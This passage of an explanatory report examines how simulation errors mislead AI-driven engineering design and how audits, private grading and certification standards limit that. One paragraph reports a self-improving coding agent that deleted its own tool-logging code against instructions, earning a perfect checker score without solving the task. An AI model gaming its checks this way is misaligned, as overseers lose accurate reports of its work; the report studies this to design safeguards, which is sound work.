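Better search is enough to cause this. Suppose a self-improvement lets a designer search a million candidates in the time it used to take to search 1,000. In the earlier example of the optimiser's curse, the larger search improves the benchmark score by 4.6 drag counts but the real designs by only 2.3. The other 2.3 counts are extra bias, which appears on all 100 tasks.

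If the simulator has a rare bug, real performance can fall while the score rises. In the earlier example, a designer that went from searching 100 candidates to 10,000 would score much higher on the benchmark but produce worse machines.

Some changes reduce the bias, such as a check that rejects shapes nobody could build. But a system that keeps only changes that raise its score will tend to discard these bias-reducing changes. If a check makes the real designs 1% better and removes a false gain of 3%, the simulated score falls by 2% and the system discards the check.

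Zhang and colleagues saw their own system exploit a fault in its scoring. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without running the tool, and they ran a separate experiment to stop this. The agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool, and a checking program treated any markers in the model's own text as a sign of invention. One version of the agent deleted the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The checker then detected no invented results, so this version got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes, without having solved the problem. A version that had made some real progress scored 1.67, so anyone choosing by score would have picked the wrong one.

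This fault was in a software check, not in simulated physics, but an error in a simulator can also cause the wrong changes to be selected. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agent while it rewrote itself. They found that this kind of exploit happened more often when the program was visible, so hiding it helped but did not fully prevent the problem.

### Ten accepted changes

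Small false gains can accumulate over many cycles. Suppose a system accepts ten changes, each of which raises its simulated score by 2%. The total simulated gain is 1.02¹⁰ − 1, or about 22%. Suppose also that 80% of the first gain is real, and that the real share shrinks by a fifth with each change as the easy improvements run out. The real gains are then 1.6%, 1.28%, 1.02% and so on, which compound to only about 7%.

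The benchmark does not show this, because every change adds the same 2%. After 20 changes, the simulated gain would be 49%, but the system's real gain could never exceed about 8.3%, however many changes it made.

A physical audit would reveal the problem. Engineers take the current version of the designer and the version from the last audit, give both the same tasks, build the designs and compare their real performance. The table assumes an audit after every third change and no measurement error.

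| Changes accepted | Simulated gain so far | Real gain so far | Real share of the gain since the last audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1% | 4.0% | 65% |
| 6 | 12.6% | 6.0% | 33% |
| 9 | 19.5% | 7.1% | 17% |

*An invented example of physical audits during self-improvement.*

Auditing every change would be of limited use, because the gap between simulated and real gains from a single change can be too small to detect. The first change has a simulated gain of 2% and a real gain of 1.6%. If real gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an audit on 25 tasks has a standard error of 1 point, which is too large to detect a difference of 0.4 points. By the second audit, the simulated gain since the first audit is 6.1% and the real gain is 2.0%. That difference is about four standard errors, so 25 tasks are enough to detect it. Each audit requires building 50 designs,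 one from each version for every task.

The 80% and the shrinkage are assumptions. None of the self-improvement studies described here built designs from successive versions of a designer, so none provides measured figures to replace these assumptions. The closest evidence comes from RoboBuilder, whose simulator could not rank the three strongest agents.

### Benchmarks that are the task itself

In some fields, the benchmark measures real performance directly, so s(x) equals r(x) apart from measurement noise.

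| Field | What produces the score | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program that checks every step of a proof | Whether the theorem matters |
| Program speed | Running time on a real chip | Speed on other inputs |
| AI research | Experiments that train real AI models | Larger and slower research projects |
| Chip circuits | Logic checks and estimates of power and area | Power use of the finished chip |
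| Wings, cars and robots | A model of the physics | Performance of the built design |

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, improves programs by a process similar to evolution. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), language models modify programs from a pool, an evaluator compiles and scores the results, and only high-ranking programs that give correct answers go back into the pool. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication program that helps train its Gemini language models. AlphaEvolve changed only how the program divided up its work, so the answers stayed correct. Google timed each version on real chips and kept half of the input sizes out of the search for testing. The new version was 23% faster on average than the one Google's engineers had written.

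That reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because the program is just one part of training. A benchmark with no sim-to-real gap can still measure something narrower than what its users care about.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model under test described each experiment, and a fixed coding agent ran it on a real graphics processor. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model saw only its validation results, while its final score came from a hidden test set. An AI auditor searched every run for rule-breaking, and people confirmed its findings. The auditor flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions.

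These scores are strong evidence about the tasks in the benchmark, since nothing in those tasks is simulated. Their implications for AI research in general are less clear, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify, and ran each experiment on one processor. The rate of improvement also depends on the measure. On Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of computing efficiency, the best models have doubled their performance every 3.0 months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months.

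Chip circuits are an intermediate case, because engineers can check a circuit's logic without a physical test, but its power use also depends on the finished chip. AlphaEvolve once rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPU chips to remove unnecessary bits. Verification software and the chip's designers could confirm that the new circuit still gave the right answers. Google's standard design tools found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that one of the system's circuit designs is now in the company's next generation of chips, but gives no measurements of its power or area.

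AlphaEvolve also produced a simulated gain that held up in practice. It wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google tested the rule on more recent workloads, then introduced it across all its machines and measured the effect. The measurements confirmed the simulated results, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of total computing capacity. This system was easier to simulate than a wind-tunnel test, because the simulator replayed records of how much processing and memory each job needed and did not have to predict turbulence or friction.

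*The Eon of Simulation*, a personal essay, argues that self-improvement's effect on the world is limited by how efficiently a simulation runs and how well its solutions transfer to reality. AI experiments on computers do well on both, but aerodynamic design has to trade one against the other.

### A self-improving drag predictor

*A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the self-improvement cycle to a surrogate model used in car design. The system evolves the program that trains the surrogate, including how it prepares the data, what kind of network it uses and which errors it penalises. After each attempt, a language model receives the score and a record of what failed, and uses them to write the next version.

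The score depends mainly on sign accuracy, which is how often the surrogate correctly predicts whether drag rises or falls between two designs. In one run, the first programs crashed and scored zero. The score jumped to 0.698 when the system began training the surrogate to rank pairs of cars. It later reached 0.927 with a new type of network from a separate population of programs. With the best language model, the score averaged 0.9335 over three runs, and the sign accuracy was 91.8%.

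This is good evidence that the system learned to write surrogates that agree with CFD. Ren and colleagues require the test cars to come from different vehicle families, design phases or basic shapes than the training cars, so a surrogate cannot score well by recognising near-copies. They also reject any program that uses leaked information and repeat the training with different random starting points. But CFD supplied the correct answers, and they report no new CFD run or wind-tunnel test of a car that a surrogate had helped choose.

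The score also changes little with the size of the surrogate's errors. The average error enters the score as 1/(1 + error), so halving the error from 0.028 to 0.014 would raise that term only from 0.973 to 0.986. If these errors are in units of drag coefficient, 0.028 is 280 drag counts, or roughly a tenth of a typical car's drag. A surrogate with errors that large can still compare two similar cars if its errors for both are alike. The sign accuracy does not show whether it can do so for the leading candidates in a search, which may be closer together than the pairs in the test.

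Ren and colleagues recommend sending the top-ranked designs and any uncertain ones to CFD, adding the results to the surrogate's training data, and switching the surrogate off if its predictions keep failing.

### Safeguards

**Hidden tasks** show whether a change helps beyond the tasks used to select it. Zhang and colleagues tested their evolved agents on benchmarks that played no part in their evolution. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the problems in Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for an agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%, far short of the 50% achieved by evolution on SWE-bench. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different language models to score the agents, but it shows that the same kind of self-improvement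 can carry over well in one case and poorly in another.

Hidden tasks do not expose simulator error. If the same simulator scores the visible and the hidden tasks, a designer that exploits the simulator will do well on both.

**Private grading** keeps the test cases and the scoring program where the system cannot read or change them. In EdgeBench, the agent works in one isolated software environment and submits its work to another, which grades it. The grader also scores regular snapshots of the work without showing the agent the results. The measurements the grader uses need the same protection. The coding agent was able to delete its markers because its own code wrote the log. If a separate program had recorded the tool calls, deleting the markers would not have helped it.

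A system can still learn a lot about a private grader from its scores. In one EdgeBench run, an agent made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and 27 of them clearly improved its best result. With that much feedback, a design agent could adapt to a simulator's errors without seeing its code. TasteVal guards against this with a separate test set whose scores the model never receives.

**A held-out simulator** can reveal some of the bias that hidden tasks miss. Engineers score each accepted version in a second simulator that the system never uses. As with a single winning design, this check is weaker if the two simulators share errors. In the invented example, suppose that half of each false gain comes from shared errors. The second simulator would then show a total gain of about 14%, compared with 22% in the first and 7% in reality. The engineers would know that the first simulator overstated the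 gain but would underestimate by how much. They also can't use the second simulator to decide which changes to accept, or the system will start to select for that simulator's errors as well.

Liu and colleagues recommend screening robot designs under realistic uncertainty in mass, friction and delay, and checking whether a design's success depends on a quirk of the simulator. They add that shortlisted designs still need hardware tests.

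**Physical audits** are the only one of these safeguards that measures R(d). To estimate a designer's average output, engineers should choose the audit tasks at random and build whatever each version recommends. The tasks should be new each time so that the system cannot adapt to them.

A **stopping rule** specifies which audit results should end the process. Engineers should set it before the first cycle, because a rising score tempts them to continue. They could, for example, stop when less than half of the simulated gain since the last audit is real. In the invented example, this rule would stop the system after the sixth change, with a real gain of 6.0%. The next four changes would have added only 1.3 percentage points, so the effort would be better spent on correcting the simulator.

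A sudden jump in the score, such as the coding agent's perfect score after two changes, justifies an audit ahead of schedule. So does a new version whose designs lie outside the simulator's validated domain. If an audit shows that real performance has fallen, the engineers should go back to the last version that passed, so they need to keep a copy of every version and its designs.

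## When simulation can replace a physical test

A physical audit checks a whole series of accepted changes, but engineers must also judge single designs, and they cannot build every one that scores well. A simulated gain can sometimes justify a decision without a physical test of the new design, but only if someone has already checked the simulator against measurements of real designs.

### Five conditions

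An engineer can accept a simulated gain without testing the new design if:

- the simulator includes and resolves the physics behind the gain
- the design is inside the simulator's validated domain
- the gain is large compared with the error of the difference, after an allowance for selection
- an independent simulator also shows a gain
- the consequences of being wrong are tolerable.

A simulator resolves the physics if a finer mesh would barely change the predicted difference between two designs. Refining the mesh does not reveal whether the simulator omits an effect that favours one design, such as stud joints that can separate, so engineers have to know from experiments which effects matter.

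The validated domain matters because an error estimate from past tests applies only to designs with a similar shape and similar flow. A wing with ordinary dimensions can still have a stronger shock than any wing the engineers have tested.

The allowance for selection is the same shrinkage as in the optimiser's curse, applied here to the difference between two designs. Let G be the simulated gain and σ_D the standard deviation of the error in the difference. Suppose that the real gains of the candidates average zero, with standard deviation τ, and that gains and errors are normal and independent. Then

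expected real gain = λG, where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ_D²), and

chance that the new design is really better = Φ(√λ × G/σ_D),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Without the factor √λ, the formula would treat the winner of a search like a design that someone had picked at random.

For any design chosen by a search, an independent second simulator should show a smaller gain than the first, so an engineer who required the full gain in both would reject many good designs.

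The consequences of an error determine how much doubt is acceptable. A new design might have a probability p of being worse than the old one, with a loss of L if a worse design is adopted. If a test that always catches the mistake costs C, it is worth paying for when pL > C. If p is 2%, L must be more than 50 times C. This calculation works for financial losses such as higher fuel bills, but regulators require a fixed level of safety and don't let manufacturers trade passengers' lives against the price of a test.

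A large gain can make up for a large σ_D, but not for missing physics or an unfamiliar design, because σ_D is then unknown.

### Certification by analysis

Aircraft regulators have had to decide which simulated results they will accept in place of a test. Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that it meets hundreds or thousands of safety requirements. Keith Button reported in *Aerospace America* in about 2022 that the flight tests usually take 12 to 18 months. Certification by analysis replaces some of these flight tests, or some structural ground tests, with calculations that give an equivalent level of safety.

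Certification still rests fundamentally on physical testing, according to *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center. One established exception is the radome, a cover that protects an antenna on top of the fuselage. Manufacturers have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, including those on the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8.

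A radome could create a shock or a patch of separated flow that shakes the aircraft, so the manufacturer has to show that there is no excessive vibration up to the highest speed demonstrated in a dive. A draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, prepared after September 2025 by the US regulator, sets out how CFD can help:

1. The manufacturer agrees the validation cases with the FAA in advance.
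2. It compares its CFD with flight or wind-tunnel measurements on a similar modification, at speeds up to the dive speed.
3. If that case has no shocks or separated flow, it adds another case that does.
4. It identifies the critical flight conditions, simulates them, and analyses the effect of every simplification in the model.
5. It flies the modified aircraft to its normal maximum speed and checks for buffeting.

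If the FAA accepts the results, the manufacturer may not need to repeat the dive. The third step prevents a manufacturer from validating a simulator on smooth flow and then relying on it to rule out rough flow. The procedure requires qualified analysts and a flight at normal speeds, but not an independent simulator. A completely new type of aircraft must still make the dive at several altitudes.

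The European regulator has a similar position on structures. In *Modelling & Simulation*, a memorandum proposed in 2020, EASA writes that a manufacturer can show compliance "by test only, or by analysis supported by test". It distinguishes three cases:

| Where the new design lies | EASA's example | What the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the validated domain | Less severe loads on a wing that passed tests at the critical loads | Analysis |
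| Partly outside | A heavier version of an approved aircraft | Analysis, sometimes with limited extra tests |
| Outside | A bird striking a composite structure when earlier tests used metal | New test data |

EASA also suggests setting a threshold, such as testing any part whose predicted strain exceeds 80% of the allowable maximum. It warns that many minor changes can add up to a major one. This applies well to automated search, where a hundred small changes can produce a design far from any that engineers have tested.

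EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* listed the memorandum in December 2025 as still under review after public comments. In practice the agency decides case by case, and its specialist Willem Doeland told Button that the FAA's thinking was the same. Doeland said the need for testing grows "the further you move away from where you are comfortable with".

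*A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery and colleagues, NASA, 2021) is a plan for developing the methods and has no legal force. Coleman and colleagues cite it on the need for robust, accurate and affordable tools. According to Bekemeyer and colleagues, it includes a separate programme for quantifying uncertainty and proposes the addition of a radome as a use case.

A companion document from the same year, AIAA's *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification*, recommends that the manufacturer control its models and data, verify the models, verify that its staff applied them correctly, validate them against measurements, justify their accuracy despite the remaining errors, and assess whether they suit the requirement. AIAA endorses no specific method and leaves the decision to the manufacturer and the regulator.

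Schaefer, Bekemeyer and colleagues expect wider use of certification by analysis between 2040 and 2050 if researchers close the remaining gaps (*Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, 2024). Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, told Button that analysis could eventually replace half of the flights in a test programme. At NASA's 2025 workshop, some specialists thought this was far off because flight tests still produce aerodynamic surprises.

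Bekemeyer and colleagues set a test exercise for certification by analysis, asking teams to predict the loads on a radome added to the Common Research Model and listing 21 sources of uncertainty to account for. These include differences between the designed and built shapes, errors in the reference measurements, and the use of a model validated on one kind of flow to predict another. The teams are due to present their results in January 2027. Regulators have yet to settle how confident a manufacturer must be, and the exercise does not set a required level.

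It also leaves out rare events and unknown problems, which engineers usually cover with safety factors. On a real aircraft, a bird strike often determines how strong a radome has to be, so a perfect prediction of the air loads would not show that the radome was strong enough.

Simulation can also make physical tests safer. The NTSB found that Gulfstream had not checked the G650's take-off speeds with a simulation or a physics-based analysis. According to Button, the NTSB concluded that such a check could have shown, before the fatal test flight, that the pilots could not take off safely at the target speed.

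### Matching the evidence to the consequences

Credibility standards set out what evidence a simulation needs before someone relies on it. NASA wrote its own standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage to the heat-resistant tiles with a program called Crater, whose database covered only much smaller pieces of debris.

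Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the program had overestimated damage in the past. They had no evidence that it would also do so for a piece hundreds of times larger than those used to validate it. When a simulation is used outside its validated domain, engineers can trust neither its prediction nor their usual correction to it. A better tile prediction might not have saved the crew, because the fatal hole was in the edge of the wing, which Crater did not cover.

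Under NASA-STD-7009, analysts should provide more evidence for a simulation when a wrong decision would be more serious, and when the decision depends more on the simulation and less on other evidence. The original 2008 version graded eight factors from 0 to 4, including validation, the quality of the inputs and the qualifications of the people involved. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) cites a revised version from 2024.

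The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) uses the same two questions in V&V 40, its standard for medical devices. For helicopters, *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) bases the requirements on influence, predictability and credibility. For example, the same CFD program could need very different evidence in three uses:

| Decision | Dependence on simulation | Consequence of an error | Reasonable evidence |
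|---|---|---|---|
| Choose ten wings for the wind tunnel | High | A wasted tunnel model | Mesh checks and past accuracy on similar wings |
| Approve a small change to a fairing | High | Higher fuel use | Validation on a similar change, and a second simulator |
| Set a minimum take-off speed | Should be low | Loss of the aircraft | Flight tests, with simulation in support |

*An invented example of how the two questions affect the evidence required.*

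Another ASME standard, V&V 20, gives a way to calculate what a physical comparison shows. If S is the simulated result and D is the measurement, the comparison error is E = S − D. Its uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

where the three terms come from the numerical solution, the simulator's inputs and the measurement. The error in the simulator's physics probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

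Suppose CFD gives a drag of 262 counts, a wind tunnel gives 258, and the three uncertainties are 1, 1 and 2 counts. Then u_val is √6, or about 2.4, and the physics error is probably between 1.6 and 6.4 counts. If the tunnel's uncertainty were 10 counts, the range would be about −6 to 14, and the same 4-count difference would be weak evidence that the simulator could detect a gain of 5 counts.

These standards describe the evidence but leave the pass mark to whoever makes the decision. An automated design system that follows one of them could still accept weak evidence if it chose its own pass mark.

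### Weapons, Mars landers and chips

Some fields rely on simulation because a complete test is forbidden, impossible or very expensive. Each still uses a large amount of physical data.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Its weapons laboratories now use simulations to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. They check the simulations against records of the old tests, and against new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Some of these experiments use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and others use lasers to produce extreme temperatures and pressures. The laboratories also take weapons apart every year to look for signs of ageing.

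Nuclear weapons laboratories summarise their results with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin M is the difference between the predicted performance and the minimum that a weapon needs, and U is the uncertainty in that difference. If a part needs 10 units of energy and the simulation predicts 14, M is 4. If U is 2, the ratio M/U is 2, so the part should work even if the prediction is off by the full 2 units. The weak point is U, which depends partly on expert judgement and cannot include effects that nobody has thought of. Staying close to designs that worked in past tests reduces the risk of missing such an effect, but would also prevent an optimiser from exploring freely.

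Engineers cannot test a whole Mars landing on Earth, where the air is about a hundred times as dense and gravity is more than twice as strong. Instead, they simulate thousands of landings with different winds, air densities and equipment faults, and test the parts separately. Before the Perseverance rover landed in 2021, NASA tested the rover's parachute at supersonic speed on three rocket flights high in Earth's atmosphere. A different parachute had torn apart in two earlier supersonic tests, in 2014 and 2015. Sensors on landers that reach Mars provide data for the next simulation.

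A fault can still arise from how the parts interact. Europe's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in 2016. After its parachute opened, it rotated faster than its designers had expected, which overloaded a sensor. The software then calculated that the lander was below the ground, so it released the parachute while the lander was still kilometres up. The inquiry partly blamed how the designers had modelled the parachute's motion.

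Chip designers can simulate digital logic almost exactly, but many chips still need a respin, which means changing the design and manufacturing the chip again. In the 2024 Wilson Research Group survey for Siemens, only 14% of custom chip projects succeeded without one, down from 24% in 2022 and the lowest share the survey had recorded.

Only some of these failures come from errors in simulated physics. Some respins follow a change in the specification, and others fix logic errors that appear only under conditions the designers never simulated. Even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test. A mathematical proof can cover all of them for one adder, but it can rarely cover a whole chip and its software. To predict speed and power, the simulators also depend on measurements of transistors on test chips.

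| Field | Physical data still needed | How engineers limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Old explosive tests, smaller experiments, dismantled weapons | Staying close to tested designs and keeping a margin |
| Mars landers | Tests of parts, measurements from earlier landings | Simulating many conditions and keeping a margin |
| Chips | Measured transistors, tests of the first chips | Budgeting time and money for a respin |

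An AI system that designs wings could use parts of all three approaches. The one used for chips is suitable only if a failed first attempt is affordable and hurts no one.

### A claimed gain of five drag counts

Suppose that a design agent makes a small change to an airliner wing that engineers have already tested, and reports 5 counts less drag at cruise. As in the earlier example, the simulator's error has a standard deviation of 4 counts and a correlation of 0.9 between the old and new wings, so σ_D is 1.8 counts. Suppose also that the real gains from such small changes have a standard deviation of 2 counts.

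Then λ is 4/(4 + 3.2), or 0.56. The expected real gain is 2.8 counts, and the chance that the new wing is better is 98%. A second simulator with an independent error of the same size should show a gain of about 2.8 counts. If it does, the chance rises to 99.5%.

Suppose the agent reports the same 5-count gain for a new configuration near stall. At the fifth High Lift workshop, drag predictions for a plain wing and fuselage near maximum lift spanned 40 counts. If the predictions were evenly spread, their standard deviation would be about 12 counts. If the errors for two very different shapes have a correlation of 0.3, σ_D is 14.2 counts. Even if real gains vary more between new configurations, with a standard deviation of 10 counts, the expected real gain is 1.7 counts and the chance that the new design is better is only 58%. These estimates may be optimistic, because the scatter between predictions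 does not include errors that all the predictions share.

| Condition | Small change at cruise | New configuration near stall |
|---|---|---|
| Known and resolved physics | Pass: the flow is mostly attached | Fail: RANS does not predict separation reliably |
| Validated domain | Pass: engineers tested the original wing at cruise | Fail: nobody has tested a similar shape |
| Gain against error | Pass: 98% chance of a real gain | Fail: 58% chance |
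| Independent simulator | Pass if it shows about 3 counts | Fail: programs differ by far more than 5 counts |
| Tolerable consequences | Pass: the aircraft burns more fuel than expected | Fail if the result affects a stall limit |

The engineers could accept the cruise change without a new wind-tunnel test. *Approaches for Quantifying Uncertainties in Computational Modeling for Aerospace Applications* (Schaefer, Romero and colleagues, 2019) treats a single simulation as sufficient for ordinary engineering at cruise, because engineers have validated their models well there. When the design comes from an automated search, engineers also need to allow for selection.

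For the design near stall, the engineers could first run a scale-resolving simulation of both shapes. The simulation might show that the gain came from a patch of separation that RANS predicted wrongly, but it could not confirm a gain of 5 drag counts. The cheapest test that could settle which design has less drag is a comparison in one low-speed wind tunnel, using a single fuselage model with interchangeable wings on the same mounting.

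They would also have to repeat each measurement. If a single drag measurement near stall has a random error of 3 counts, the difference between two wings measured once each has an error of 3√2, or about 4.2 counts, which is too large. Measuring each wing eight times reduces that error to 3√(2/8), or 1.5 counts.

A pressurised tunnel would be best, because the engineers could raise the Reynolds number by raising the pressure and check whether the difference between the wings stays the same. If it changes, they would need a test closer to flight conditions. The drag gain alone may not justify the cost of the tests, since airliners spend little time near stall. But the same runs measure maximum lift and stall angle, which matter much more than drag near stall.

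### Direction, size and safety

The engineers can be fairly confident that the new cruise wing is better than the old one, but not about how much better. The 95% range for the real gain is about 0.2 to 5.4 counts. That is enough to choose the new wing if both cost the same to build, but not to promise an airline the full saving, because the chance of a real gain of at least 5 counts is only about 5%. The engineers would have to measure both wings to estimate the gain more precisely.

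Knowing the direction and size of a change in drag doesn't show that the wing is safe, because safety also depends on conditions that the optimiser never scored. A design change that reduces drag at cruise could also change how the wing stalls or make it more prone to flutter. EASA's rules require flight tests for flutter unless the manufacturer shows that a design change has an insignificant effect on flutter.

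Certification also requires far higher reliability than comparing designs does. Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor and one of the writers of NASA's guide, told Button that simulations for certification should show that an aircraft meets a safety threshold at least 99.9999% of the time. A 98% chance of lower drag is a good reason to choose a design, but a 2% chance of a wing failing would be unacceptable.

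Some dangers come from the condition of the aircraft in service. In a conference talk on flutter, EASA (2026) listed past safety orders about a missing pin in an aileron, worn parts, poor lubrication and trapped water. A simulator that models the aircraft as designed would miss all of these, even if it predicted the drag perfectly.

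## How far physical testing limits the speed of AI-driven engineering

Engineers still have to build and test a new aircraft after an AI system designs it. If that work takes up most of the schedule, even an instant design saves little time overall.

### The bottleneck formula

Let p be the share of a programme's schedule that AI accelerates, and k the factor by which it does so. The rest of the schedule still takes 1 − p of the original time, and the accelerated part takes p/k, so

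speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. The same law applies to an engineering project. Suppose AI makes tasks that take up a fraction p of the project's time k times faster, while the rest, including physical testing, takes as long as before. The project's overall speed-up then cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large k becomes.

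Suppose an aircraft programme takes eight years: three for design, three for building and ground tests, and two for flight tests and certification. Design then takes up 3/8 of the schedule.

| Change | Design | Building and ground tests | Flight tests and certification | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 3 years | 2 years | 8 years | 1 |
| Design 10 times faster | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
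| Design 100 times faster | 0.03 | 3 | 2 | 5.03 | 1.6 |
| Design 100 times faster, the rest twice as fast | 0.03 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.53 | 3.2 |

*An invented aircraft programme.*

Halving the time for flight tests and certification saves a year, while speeding up design a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves only about three months.

The formula treats the stages as separate, but a fault that appears in a flight test sends the engineers back to design. For this kind of delay, the simulator's accuracy matters more than its speed. Suppose flight tests reveal four faults, one after another, and each takes a month of redesign and three months of rebuilding and retesting. Making redesign 100 times faster would cut the delay from 16 months to about 12. If a more accurate simulator let the engineers catch two of the faults before building, the delay would fall to eight months, even with no change in the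 speed of redesign.

A company with instant design could also run many programmes at once. It would produce more aircraft per decade, but each would still take about five years. A design system that learns from its own machines would have to wait for the results from one generation before using them in the next. In ten years it would complete about two generations on the five-year schedule, and about four on the 2.5-year one.

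### How long real programmes take

| Aircraft | Launch or announcement to first flight | First flight to entry into service |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | 3.7 years (1990 to 1994) | 1 year |
| Dassault Falcon 7X | 3.9 years (2001 to 2005) | 2.1 years |
| Boeing 777X | 6.2 years (2013 to 2020) | 6.9 years so far |
| Beechcraft Denali | 6.3 years (2015 to 2021) | 5 years so far |

*Programme times for two airliners, a business jet and a single-engine turboprop, to December 2026.*

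We cannot work out p from these dates, because they do not separate design from building, and design work often starts before a company announces an aircraft. But the dates do show that flight tests need not take many years. The original 777 was certified about ten months after its first flight, with the simulators of the early 1990s. Something other than the time that flight tests require must therefore account for much of the time recent programmes have spent since their first flights.

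The 777X is late partly because Boeing has had to wait for one component, the engine, to pass its tests. The engine first ran in 2016 and received its own certificate in 2020. But *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming 'Very Soon,' Boeing CEO Says* (Vasile, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a problem with a seal in the engine was still holding up the tests for long routes far from a diversion airport. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that the engine's manufacturer had to do more testing than planned, and that some of the aircraft's tests might continue into 2027.

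Paperwork can also be the bottleneck. Boeing had finished flight tests of another airliner, the 737 MAX 10, but was still completing the documents, which the FAA then had to review. AI could write such documents much faster than people do, but the programme's speed would then depend on how fast the FAA could check them.

### What companies claim for AI design tools

Otto Aerospace, a Texas company, is developing the Phantom 3500, a business jet whose design relies on laminar flow. According to AVweb's *Otto Aerospace Touts AI Aircraft Design Tool*, the company says an AI model trained on CFD results and wind-tunnel data cuts design evaluations from months or years to a day. It also says its approach could produce aircraft that burn up to 60% less fuel.

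Even if the one-day figure is right, it gives k for only one task and leaves p unknown. Otto's schedule suggests p is modest. *Otto Aerospace Sets Certification Basis For Phantom 3500* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that the company still planned a first flight in 2027. The prototype's wing and tail structures are also due that year, according to *Sonaca To Build Wings, Empennage for Otto’s Phantom 3500* (AIN, 2026). *Otto to Build Fuel-Saving Bizjet Manufacturing Hub in 2028* (Daleo, 2026) gives a target of around 2030 for certification and deliveries. That leaves roughly three years between first flight and delivery, longer than the Falcon 7X took.

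The fuel saving is predicted for an aircraft that has not flown, and it depends on the flow staying laminar despite small manufacturing flaws that computer models leave out. Otto's earlier laminar-flow demonstrator, the Celera 500L, was never certified.

The French company Beyond Aero is developing a six-seat aircraft with hydrogen fuel cells. Its AeroAI system drafts analyses and certification documents and traces the effects of each design change. Corporate Jet Investor's *Beyond Aero using agentic AI to speed aircraft development* (2026) reports the company's claim that analysis cycles have shrunk from months to days. The design target is for AeroAI to list the consequences of a change and propose actions in under 24 hours, which the company compares with an industry average of 17 days for a medium-sized change.

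Beyond Aero also claims to have cut the engineer-hours per page of certification documents by "more than 200%". This is impossible, since a cut of 100% would leave no hours. If the company meant that its engineers now produce three times as many pages per hour, the cut is 67%.

Producing documents faster could matter more than designing faster. If paperwork takes up 1.25 of the five years that follow design in the invented programme, and design is already 100 times faster, then making the paperwork ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up from 1.6 to 2.0. But an engineer at Beyond Aero has to check and sign everything the system produces, because its design suggestions can contain errors such as a reversed sign. The time these checks take limits k. The company expects its aircraft to enter service in the early 2030s.

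Neither company has yet shown that AI shortened a whole aircraft programme. Otto could provide better evidence by publishing its drag predictions before the first flight and the measurements afterwards. A test campaign much shorter than the 777's ten months would also suggest that better design had left fewer faults to find, though a business jet is simpler to certify.

### A test aircraft for many experiments

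Engineers can also shorten the tests themselves. In November 2026, NASA announced an experimental aircraft for this purpose, the X-70 Fractal. It should make its first flight within two years, according to *What We Know About the X-70 Fractal, NASA’s Newest X-Plane* (Daleo, 2026). NASA has often built a new aircraft for one research mission, but *NASA Pushes Further Ahead With The Non-Space Side Of Its Mission* (Werner, 2026) explains that the X-70 will carry many different experiments on one airframe.

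The piloted X-70 will cruise at three-quarters of the speed of sound and carry up to 2,000 pounds (about 900 kilograms) of experimental equipment inside or outside. According to *NASA Unveils X-70 Experimental Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026), researchers will be able to swap equipment between flights and quickly reconfigure the flight controls to test different handling.

Suppose an experiment with its own aircraft would take three years to build and one year to fly. If using the X-70 cut the preparation to six months, the experiment would take 1.5 years instead of four, a speed-up of about 2.7 times. The X-70 would help most with control software, sensors and other equipment that fits on an existing aircraft. NASA has not described swapping the wings, so a new wing shape would probably still need its own test aircraft, though engineers might be able to fly a small section of it as an external payload.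 NASA has also not published a detailed test schedule, so it is not yet clear how many experiments the X-70 will fly each year.

### Getting more from each test

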